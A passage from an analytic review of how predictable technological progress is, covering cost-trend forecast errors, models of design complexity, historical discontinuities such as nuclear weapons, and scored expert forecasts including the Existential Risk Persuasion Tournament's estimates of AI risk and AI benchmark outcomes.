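with an R² of 0.87, which means that the line accounts for 87% of the variation in K. The cost of milk fell by 2% a year with yearly shocks of about 2%. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84 log units a year, and a typical shock of 0.83 log units was enough to more than double the cost or cut it by more than half.

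Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect this pattern. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations. Neither explanation involves complexity, and their data don't include how many parts a product has or how strongly the parts depend on one another.

There is no sign in the individual entries that having many parts makes a trend noisier. For example, cars and phthalic anhydride, a chemical used to make plastics, both improved by about 8% a year, but the yearly shocks were about 5% for cars, which have thousands of parts, and 15% for the chemical. One pair is not enough evidence to draw a conclusion, particularly since the data for cars measure performance instead of cost. A plausible reason for the difference is that when a product has many parts that improve separately, a bad year for one may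 coincide with a good year for another.

### The time until a technology crosses a threshold

Farmer and Lafond forecast what a technology will cost at a given date. A regulator might want to know when the cost will fall below a threshold, such as the price at which small groups can afford a dangerous tool. The calculation below isn't in their paper, but it uses their formula and their line for K. It assumes 21 years of data (m = 20) and that the cost must fall by one log unit, to about 37% of its present level.

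At an improvement rate of 0.10 log units a year, roughly 10%, the threshold is ten years away and K is 0.096. The expected squared error is 19/17 × (10 + 100/20), or 16.8. Multiplying its square root, 4.1, by K gives an error of 0.39 log units. The technology needs about 3.9 years to improve by that much, so the forecast date is typically wrong by that long. At 0.50 log units a year, the threshold is two years away, K is 0.40, and the typical error is about 1.3 years.

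| Improvement per year (log units) | Years to threshold | Typical error, independent shocks (years) | Error as share of time left | Share if shocks come in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 7.8 | 39% | 53% |
| 0.10 | 10 | 3.9 | 39% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.9 | 49% | 63% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.3 | 63% | 75% |

The error for the fast technology is smaller in years but larger as a share of the time left, because good and bad years have less chance to cancel out over a short period.

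The size of the increase depends on the line fitted for K. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve in which noise grows more slowly than speed. It fits the data less well (R² of 0.73), and under it the share rises only from 40% to 48%. Some fast technologies are also fairly steady. Transistors, for example, improved by 0.50 log units a year with a K of 0.24, well below the line.

A fast technology has a larger relative forecast error, so it is more likely to arrive before a planned response is ready. Suppose a government needs half of the expected time to respond, which is five years for a technology improving at 0.10 and one year for one improving at 0.50. If shocks come in runs, the chance that the cost will already be below the threshold by then is about 6% for the slower technology and 12% for the faster one.

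But a government can rarely shorten its response in that way. If a rule takes five years regardless, it comes about three years too late for the faster technology, even with a perfect forecast. Faster change does harm mainly by shortening the lead time, though it also makes the technology less predictable.

### Why interdependent designs improve slowly and in jumps

Explaining how complexity affects the rate of improvement requires a model of how engineers improve a design. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) treats a technology as n components, each with its own cost. Changing one component also changes the costs of the components that depend on it. In the simplest version, each change affects d components, including the one the engineer set out to change.

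Improvement happens by trial and error. An engineer picks a component at random and draws new costs for the d components that the change affects. The engineer keeps the new version if the combined cost of these components falls, and otherwise goes back to the old one.

With independent components (d = 1), progress slows because each success makes the next one less likely. Suppose the current cost is c and each attempt produces a new cost that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The chance that the new cost is lower is c, and a successful attempt halves the cost on average. Each attempt therefore reduces the cost by about c²/2, so the cost eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts.

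If each change affects d components, all d new costs have to be low enough together. The chance of this is proportional to c^d, in the same way that the chance of rolling only ones falls with each extra die. McNerney and colleagues also include a number γ for how hard it is to find a better version of a single component, which makes the chance proportional to c^(γd). A successful attempt still reduces the cost by an amount proportional to c, so

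dc/dt ∝ −c × c^(γd)

After many attempts, the solution is a power law:

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

To halve the cost, engineers have to make 2^(γd) times as many attempts in total. With γ = 1, that means twice as many attempts if the components are independent, eight times as many if each change affects three components, and 1,024 times as many if each affects ten.

The number of components, n, doesn't appear in the exponent. A design with more parts takes longer to start improving, but its long-run rate of improvement depends only on how the parts are connected. Of the two meanings of complexity, only interdependence slows long-run progress.

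In real designs, some parts affect many others and some affect few. An engineer can improve a part by changing it or by changing another part that affects it. The easiest change is the one that affects the fewest parts in total. McNerney and colleagues find this number for each part and define the design complexity, d*, as the largest of these numbers. The exponent becomes 1/(γd*), because the part that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for nearly all of the remaining cost.

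Such bottlenecks also affect how steady progress is. In one simulation with seven components, four were equally hard to improve. Their fluctuations partly averaged out, so the total cost fell fairly smoothly. In another, one component was the bottleneck because even the easiest way to improve it affected four components, while the easiest way to improve the next hardest affected only two. The total cost stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly whenever an attempt to improve the bottleneck succeeded.

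The model implies that a dangerous technology with strongly interdependent parts will take longer on average to become cheap or powerful, which gives people more time. But if a single bottleneck causes the delay, the date of a breakthrough is hard to predict, and it may come after years without visible progress. People watching such a technology could easily mistake the lack of progress for a lasting limit.

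McNerney and colleagues proposed the model for others to test and did not compare its predictions with the history of actual designs. They suggest testing it with the charts engineers already draw up to show which parts affect which, such as one for a car's brake system with 13 components. This would be difficult because γ also affects the rate of improvement and is hard to measure separately. The model also leaves out designers' ability to learn from past attempts and rearrange the connections between components. Splitting an interdependent design into modules lowers d*, which should speed up progress. Modularity would then make failures easier to contain but shorten the time before a technology reaches a dangerous level.

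### Experience curves

Nobody counts attempts at improvement, so researchers usually use the total number of units produced instead. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of making aircraft fell by a constant percentage with each doubling of total production. This relationship is called an experience curve or Wright's law. A 20% fall per doubling is common, and the model of McNerney and colleagues gives the same figure if γd* is 3.

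*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared experience curves with a simple time trend on 51 of the technologies from the earlier study. The experience curve forecast only slightly better, although it used more information, including the actual future production figures, which no real forecaster would have. The two methods usually made errors in the same direction and of similar size.

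Total production tends to grow at a steady percentage rate, and when it does, we can't tell from the data whether experience or something else that changes with time makes a product cheaper. Lafond and colleagues found that the total production of solar panels grew by about 0.32 log units a year, and that each log unit of extra production came with a fall in price of 0.38 log units. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 0.12 log units a year, the same as the price trend over time.

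The difference matters when someone intervenes. If experience causes the fall in cost, a rule that halved the growth of solar production would also halve the rate at which panels become cheaper, and a fall of one log unit would take about 17 years instead of eight. In that case, restricting the use of a hazardous technology would delay its further improvement and lengthen lead time. If costs fall for other reasons, such as research in a different industry, the same restrictions would gain much less time. Lafond and colleagues point out that falling costs may also cause production to grow, because people buy more of a product when its price falls.

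### How often technologies jump

A random walk with constant drift assumes that the future will resemble the past. The most worrying surprises would be sudden departures from the trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group updated until 2020, is the largest collection of such cases. It measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a quantity had been growing by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

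AI Impacts counted any jump of at least ten years, and called jumps of at least 100 years "large". It called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly fell outside it.

| AI Impacts' survey of 38 trends | Count |
|---|---|
| Jumps of at least ten years | 88 |
| Jumps of at least 100 years | 39 |
| Large jumps that were also robust | 14 |
| Separate events behind the large, robust jumps | 10 |
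| Trends with at least one large, robust jump | 12 |

The group found a large and robust jump in about a third of the trends, at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. It treats these figures as a rough upper limit because it looked for trends with jumps, starting with around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have had one (AI Impacts, 2019).

A later LessWrong post, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid this bias by using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged, mostly from their Wikipedia entries, that 12 had undergone a big discontinuity. These judgements were probably generous. Of the eight technologies also in the AI Impacts survey, the post rated seven as plausible big discontinuities, but AI Impacts had confirmed only three. The author guessed that about four of the 50 would pass the stricter test.

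*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind the large, robust jumps. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, an unusually large steamship, a superconductor and two developments that bear directly on catastrophic risk. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from around 0.5 to 2 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. In 1957 the first intercontinental missile cut the time needed to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

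Someone tracking rockets, which had been improving gradually for years, could have predicted the missile's jump. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its course, so it has to be very fast to cover a long distance. The first rockets able to cross the Atlantic would therefore cross it many times faster than any plane. Until rockets had that range, they didn't count towards the record for crossing the ocean. Grace found the same pattern in the first non-stop transatlantic flight.

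The bomb was harder to foresee, and Grace lists several features that might explain its jump. It used a newly discovered physical phenomenon, it required a critical mass of material, and the United States spent enormous sums on it. By the time scientists understood that it was possible, it was already worth building at great scale. The number of parts has no obvious role in any of these features.

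Grace also asks whether trends that depend on more parts are smoother, as averaging would suggest. She leaves the question open because the eight trends closest to basic physics, which might seem to depend on the fewest parts, were not especially prone to jumps. One possible explanation, from McNerney and colleagues' model, is that a product with many parts should improve smoothly if no part dominates, but in jumps if one does.

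AI Impacts found many jumps and Farmer and Lafond found few extreme errors, but the two studies measured different things. Farmer and Lafond used the costs of products that were already on sale, whereas AI Impacts looked at records that someone thought might contain a surprise, such as the tallest building or the biggest ship. Measures of a single product feature, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. A single ambitious project can break a record for size, but making a product cheaper usually takes many improvements.

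Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the curve chosen to represent the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were following their usual exponential or linear trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were following a steeper curve that accelerated towards infinity.

After a real jump, the old rate of progress predicts later progress poorly. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For instance, the highest superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new material appeared in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A forecaster who accepted the jump but kept the old rate would have expected the next advances far too late. Grace found this pattern on a quick inspection and recommends further checks before anyone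 relies on it.

### Forecasts of American nuclear costs

The main alternative to extrapolation is to ask experts, but shared information or vested interests can make their forecasts less accurate. For example, Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

Their source is Mark Cooper, an economist at Vermont Law School, whose *The economics of nuclear reactors* (2009) found that early cost projections for a new generation of reactors were about a third of the cost implied by reactors completed in the 1990s. Older projections had been similarly optimistic. According to Greenpeace's *The economics of nuclear power* (2018), 75 American reactors were predicted to cost $45 billion and actually cost $145 billion. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, but its ratio is close to Cooper's.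 These figures exclude unfinished reactors. WISE International's *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs* reports that companies ordered more than 200 reactors and abandoned half of them.

A single error of this size would be unremarkable because nuclear costs were noisy, with a K of 0.22 in Farmer and Lafond's data. With that K and 21 years of data, a ten-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.3. But random shocks would have made some forecasts too high and others too low. Repeated errors in the same direction point to bias, and forecasters kept making them after the actual costs of earlier reactors were known.

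Complexity is only one possible reason that the costs of American reactors were hard to predict. Reactors have many strongly dependent parts, but these were also large one-off projects, safety rules changed during construction, and the companies that promoted them had a reason to quote low prices. Comparing reactors with solar panels doesn't isolate the effect of complexity, because solar panels are also smaller and mass-produced. Farmer and Lafond excluded nuclear power from their main test because its cost wasn't falling, so their success with 53 improving technologies doesn't show that the costs of a technology like nuclear power can be forecast.

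Optimism of this kind would lengthen the lead time for a dangerous technology. If a hazardous machine costs three times what its makers promised, fewer people can afford it and regulators have longer to act. But if a safer design or a new treatment costs three times what a government expected, the response may take years longer than planned.

### From cost to harm

All these series measure cost or performance, not harm. A good price forecast helps predict when a technology will become widespread, but is much less useful for predicting whether it will cause harm, by what mechanism and how severely. For example, Farmer and Lafond's data on chemicals, which come from a book published in 1972, include vinyl chloride, whose price had been falling by about 8% a year. In January 1974 the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich announced that several workers who made plastic from it had died of a rare liver cancer,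 a danger that an accurate price forecast would not have revealed.

The choice of measure matters even when a technology is known to be destructive. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, but found no clear jump in the energy released per dollar. Someone in 1945 who tracked only energy per dollar could have missed such a large change in weapons.

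Often, nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies either. Suppose experts agree that a technology will become dangerous when it is cheap enough, but some think its cost must halve and others think it must fall by a factor of 20. At an improvement rate of 0.10 log units a year, those thresholds are seven and 30 years away. That 23-year gap is far larger than the typical timing error of 3.9 years in the earlier example, and more price data wouldn't reduce it.

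Forecasters do better when the threshold is well defined. For example, a quantum computer becomes a threat to much of the world's encrypted communication once it can factor the 2,048-bit numbers that a common type of encryption relies on. Tsai and colleagues describe a 2020 forecast by Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel, who extrapolated the number and reliability of quantum computers' components and gave such a machine less than a 5% chance of existing before 2039. But the hardware needed to reach even a well-defined threshold can change. In 2019 two researchers estimated that the task would take about 20 million components of realistic quality, and in 2025 one of them, Craig Gidney, found a method that needs fewer than a million. That improvement came from better algorithms, so a forecaster who tracked only the hardware would have missed it.

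## Scored forecasts: how well experts have predicted technology and catastrophe

Extrapolating a trend requires years of measurements. Experts also make forecasts without such data, for example about whether armies will use robot scouts or whether a country will build a nuclear weapon. A few researchers have counted how many old forecasts of this kind came true.

### Three scores for old technology forecasts

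In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright scored the list in 2002. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized". About 45% of the forecasts met this standard. The best included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

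Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. If they meant that that many would come true, they were hugely overconfident. Muehlhauser leans towards that reading, though he notes that elsewhere in the book they deny trying to predict anything in particular.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored forecasts that named a year. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of that year. For example, a technology predicted in 1980 to arrive in 2000 had to arrive between 1994 and 2006. About 38 to 39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at longer ones, even though the rule allows more years of error as the horizon grows.

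The most favourable result comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two senior scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten army scientists judged the forecasts, with at least four assessing each one. A forecast was entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had built and successfully tested the system, offered it for sale or put it into use. Judges could also give partial credit. The average score was 0.76.

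| Study | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Albright, 33 years ahead | Eight judges rated it, on average, a good prediction that had come true | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years ahead | The event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the named year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues, 11 or more years ahead | Same rule | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti, 20–30 years ahead | A working system existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

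### How the scoring rule changes the result

The two studies scored forecasts differently, so the military forecasters weren't necessarily five times as good as the people who scored 14%. Suppose someone in 1996 predicted a new kind of missile for 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success because the missile existed by 2020, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because they would accept only the years from 2013 to 2027.

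A simple example shows how much the scoring rule can change a forecast's chance of success. Suppose a technology is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years, and a forecaster names year 20. The forecast has a 50% chance of success if the technology only has to arrive by then. It has a 30% chance if the error can be at most 30% of the 20-year horizon, which means the technology has to arrive between years 14 and 26.

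Kott and Perconti's own data give four different success rates:

| Rule applied to the same 81 forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| More than half true | 73% |
| Average score, with partial credit | 76% |
| At least half true | 81% |
| Pointed to a direction of research that has advanced and is still active | 89% |

*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a later article for the NATO Defense College, puts the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition. The last rule in the table is so lenient that it barely tests timing. A forecast can pass it even if nobody has yet managed to build the predicted weapon.

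The choice of statements also affects the scores. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to judge, and they removed qualifiers, so that "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". Leaving out vague statements probably raised the forecasters' scores, while removing qualifiers probably lowered them. The list also contains nearly opposite predictions from different authors. One predicted that no ground or air platform would carry laser weapons, and others predicted that aircraft would shoot down other aircraft with lasers. The average score therefore depends partly on how many authors happened to take each side.

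These rules mix up two of the four questions about predictability. A forecast that a technology will exist by a distant date is mostly about whether it will be developed, while a forecast of a particular year is about when. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. They also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. A government that relied on experts' dates therefore could not correct them with a simple rule, such as always adding five years.

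### Information technologies and physical ones

Both long-range studies found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than forecasts about physical technology. Albright's judges accepted about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication, but fewer than about half in every other field. In Kott and Perconti's study, the 38 forecasts about sensing, computing, communication and electronic warfare scored 0.87 on average, and the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Forecasts about sensors and information collection scored 0.95, while those about weapons aimed at a visible target scored 0.50.

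Fye and colleagues also found higher accuracy for computers and robots but could not explain it from their data. Albright suggested that computing power had been growing and its cost falling steadily by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. Kott and Perconti think the nature and maturity of the technologies probably matter, but find the reasons far from obvious.

Speed might explain part of the difference. Suppose a forecaster underestimates what a system requires, so that the underlying technology has to become 2.7 times better than expected (one log unit). If the technology improves by 0.50 log units a year, as is typical of transistors, the system arrives two years late. At 0.05 log units a year, it arrives 20 years late. A judge who checks only whether the system exists by 2020 may well count the forecast as correct despite a two-year delay, but not a 20-year one. On this explanation,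 forecasters understood computers no better than guns, but their misunderstanding mattered less because computers improved so quickly.

That is some evidence against the claim that faster technology is harder to predict, at least when the question is whether something will exist by a distant date. But it gives little reassurance that governments will have enough time to prepare, because this rule counts a forecast as correct even if the technology arrives 15 years early, which could leave a government unprepared.

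### What the success rates leave out

Kott and Perconti excluded nuclear, chemical and biological warfare, as well as anything too sensitive to assess from public sources. Their success rate therefore doesn't cover the weapons most likely to cause a global catastrophe, which is the most important gap for the study of catastrophic risk.

The studies also begin with lists of predictions, so they don't count technologies that nobody predicted. If a forecaster names ten technologies and all ten arrive, the score is 100%, even if an eleventh that nobody mentioned changes warfare completely. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their work, and they regard a failure to foresee a technology as just as serious as a false prediction. For catastrophes, a failure to foresee the danger is often worse. A false prediction may waste money on precautions, but if nobody predicts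 a danger, there may be no credible warning until the harm begins, which leaves no lead time.

In a later review for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, Muehlhauser concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from past long-range forecasting exercises, and gave seven reasons.

Many forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964, for instance, forecasters expected "a central data storage facility with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. This might have come true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions. Other forecasts are precise, but nobody has collected the figures needed to check them.

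The next two concern what a success rate means. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. There is also usually no baseline to show how hard the questions were. One of the few studies with a 30-year horizon, on mental health care, predicted that nine developments would happen and nine would not. Of these 18 predictions, 13 (72%) were right, but someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 5% of the time.

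Muehlhauser also finds past forecasts hard to learn from because forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, few studies could show what made some forecasts better than others, and old exercises may not resemble the forecasts people need now. He commissioned a follow-up to the study by Fye and colleagues from the same team, focused on long-range forecasts, and found its results hard to learn from too.

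Writers can therefore look at similar records and disagree about whether futurists predict well. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, thought the record of three science-fiction authors looked fine because Isaac Asimov had got about half of his fairly bold predictions right. The programmer Dan Luu accused Karnofsky of rounding up, and found that none of the futurists he could score from an independently chosen list got more than about 10% of their predictions right.

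### Forecasts of bombs and borders, 25 years later

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by asking for probabilities in advance. In 1988 and 1997 he asked experts how likely certain countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last forecast period had ended.

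They mainly used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

(f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. One who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| | Nuclear powers | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 25-year questions where a change happened | 12% | 23% |
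| Average Brier score, specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score, other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Increase in score per extra year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| False alarms among forecasts above 50%, specialists | 23% | 24% |
| False alarms among forecasts above 50%, others | 45% | 27% |

Specialists on nuclear proliferation did better than other well-educated forecasters. They raised half as many false alarms and missed fewer changes. They even beat a formula that used the true frequency of change over the following years, which nobody could have known at the time. Specialists on borders had no such advantage, and as forecasts looked further ahead, errors about borders grew 2.5 times as fast as errors about proliferation.

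Poast suggests in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that technical knowledge explains the difference. Someone who follows a nuclear programme in the news will probably misjudge its progress, and the false alarms suggest that non-specialists overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb. Understanding a border dispute takes less technical knowledge, so an attentive newspaper reader can judge it about as well as a specialist.

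This fits the distinction between complicated and complex systems. A nuclear weapons programme is a long series of technical steps, and people who know the steps can judge how far a country has to go. A border can change because of how leaders, armies, allies and minorities react to one another. If the comparison holds, specialists can foresee a danger more easily when its technological complexity consists of many dependent steps, and less easily when the politics around it are complex. But this is an interpretation, and the two topics also differed in other ways, for example in that border changes were about twice as common.

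The study is also small. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and 15 of them counted as proliferation specialists. They spent about a minute on each country. Only India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, in 2006, became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they warn that any long-range predictability they found came from easy questions in a calm period of history. They treat the study as a proof of concept. It does show that a forecast made 25 years ahead, which is longer than most laws take to write, can be better than guesswork.

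### Scoring a catastrophe that hasn't happened

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table converts each average answer into a constant yearly risk.

| Period from 1997 | Specialists | Implied yearly risk | Other forecasters | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
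| 50 years | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

The specialists' answers are fairly consistent, all implying a yearly risk of 0.5% to 0.7%. The others' answers imply a yearly risk that falls a great deal over time. They may have expected that, but more likely they started from a number that felt right for ten years and didn't raise it enough for longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues found the same tendency in the forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders. This mistake can lead people to overestimate the risk over the next decade and underestimate it over the next century.

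The specialists gave nuclear war a lower probability than the others did, and they scored better because none happened. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, their average Brier score would have been worse than the others', at 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that, as a matter of logic, whenever the best forecasters give a catastrophe the lowest probability, they will get the worst scores if it happens.

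For such questions they recommend a logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, where f is the forecast probability. Suppose a catastrophe happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The difference between the forecasts matters in practice because a government might pay for precautions against a 1% risk and ignore a 0.1% risk.

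Until a catastrophe happens, the forecaster who says that nothing will happen has the best score under either scoring rule. A better rule can penalize that forecaster's complacency only after the catastrophe.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a four-month tournament to learn whether people who disagree about catastrophic risk can persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-range questions could indicate whose long-range forecasts to believe. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

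The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each mixed team read another mixed team's arguments. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| Median estimate of the chance by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
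|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups' estimates of the probability of extinction caused by AI differ by a factor of about eight. Four months of discussion, with money at stake, hardly narrowed the gap, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

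Either the experts or the superforecasters could have been biased. People who choose to study a danger probably worry about it more than others do. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that are resolved within months or a few years. Expecting little change is usually wise on such questions, but that habit could mislead them about rare events.

Waiting a few years won't show which group is right. If each group's estimate of catastrophe from any cause is spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the experts give about a 97.7% chance of reaching the end of 2030 without one, and the superforecasters about 99.0%. Eight years without a catastrophe would therefore be only 1.3% more likely on the superforecasters' view than on the experts', which is almost no evidence for one view over the other.

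### The first answers from the tournament

By the middle of 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute scored the forecasts on these questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Four of the questions were about how well AI systems would do in tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. AI did better than most forecasters expected on all four.

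| Outcome that AI reached | Probability given by experts | Probability given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four outcomes are closely related, because the same advances in language models improved performance on all the tests. As evidence, they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If they were independent, the whole set would have been about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Because they are related, the evidence for the experts' view of AI is much weaker than that.

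The Olympiad question shows how such an error can affect planning. The median expert expected a gold medal in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. If a government in 2022 had treated a gold medal as the sign of a dangerous ability and had relied on the superforecasters, it would have expected to have 13 years to prepare. If it needed five years, it would have been two years short, because it actually had only three.

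Forecasters made the opposite error about climate technology, expecting it to advance faster than it did. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Climate technologies like these are remedies, so the direction of the error matters. If a dangerous technology arrives sooner than expected and the remedy for it arrives later, both errors leave less time to use the remedy before harm occurs. Two fields are too few to show a general pattern, and Fye and colleagues found no overall tendency for forecasts to be too early or too late.

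Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individually, however, they didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. An algorithm that assumes no change would never warn of a catastrophe, however.

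The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge the long-range estimates. But for every risk it examined, the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the least accurate. The next large group of questions can be scored in 2030, and may be more informative because it will test forecasts made eight years ahead.

### Expert panels on AI since 2022

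Since the surprise over AI, the institute has set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members make repeated forecasts and so have had the chance to learn from it. In 2026, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that recent test results suggested the panel's median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. The earlier surprise may therefore have been more than a single failure to anticipate language models.

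The repeated error is more worrying than the original one, because forecasters who have seen their mistake and still expect too little may be adjusting more slowly than the technology is changing. But a panel could underestimate AI's test scores and still be right about how soon AI will transform the economy or become dangerous, since those also depend on how people use it. The panel forecast when AI would advance and how far, so its record doesn't show whether anyone can foresee how a serious harm would happen.

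It also complicates the earlier finding that information technologies are easier to forecast than others. The military forecasters of the 1990s mostly had to predict whether a kind of system would exist after 20 years or more, whereas the participants in 2022 had to predict how well AI would perform within about two or three years. Rapid progress makes the first kind of forecast easier, because the system has probably arrived by the deadline, but it makes the second harder, because a small error about the rate of progress quickly becomes a large error about the level of performance.

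### Complexity as an unmeasured variable

These studies compare fields and forecast horizons, neither of which is a good proxy for complexity. None of the results is based on a count of a technology's parts or a measure of how strongly those parts depend on one another.

Differences in forecast accuracy between fields don't clearly follow complexity. Military command and control systems link many sensors, computers and people, yet forecasts about them scored 0.81 in Kott and Perconti's study. A laser weapon has far fewer connections to other systems, but forecasters disagreed about whether armies would have one. If anything, the highly interconnected technologies were easier to predict. They also improved fastest and attracted the most commercial investment, so this comparison is no better than the others at separating the effects of complexity from those of speed.

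The decline in accuracy at longer horizons doesn't show that complexity is the cause either. In Farmer and Lafond's model of prices, errors grow with the horizon even for a single product whose price follows a random walk. Forecasts could therefore be worse at 20 years than at five even without interacting parts.

Researchers could test directly whether complexity makes a technology harder to forecast. Engineers would first rate a set of technologies by how many parts each has and how much those parts depend on one another. Forecasters would then answer the same kinds of question about each technology, over the same horizon, and the organisers would compare the scores after allowing for how fast each technology had been improving. The tournament's format would suit this test, though the questions would take years to resolve.

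## Tests of strategic foresight methods

Strategic foresight is meant to help governments prepare for dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. Its main methods are horizon scanning, Delphi panels, scenario planning and crisis exercises. They can widen the margin between lead time and response time by finding a danger sooner or by preparing people to act faster. A faster response may help against several dangers, while an early warning helps only against the one it describes.

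### Horizon scanning

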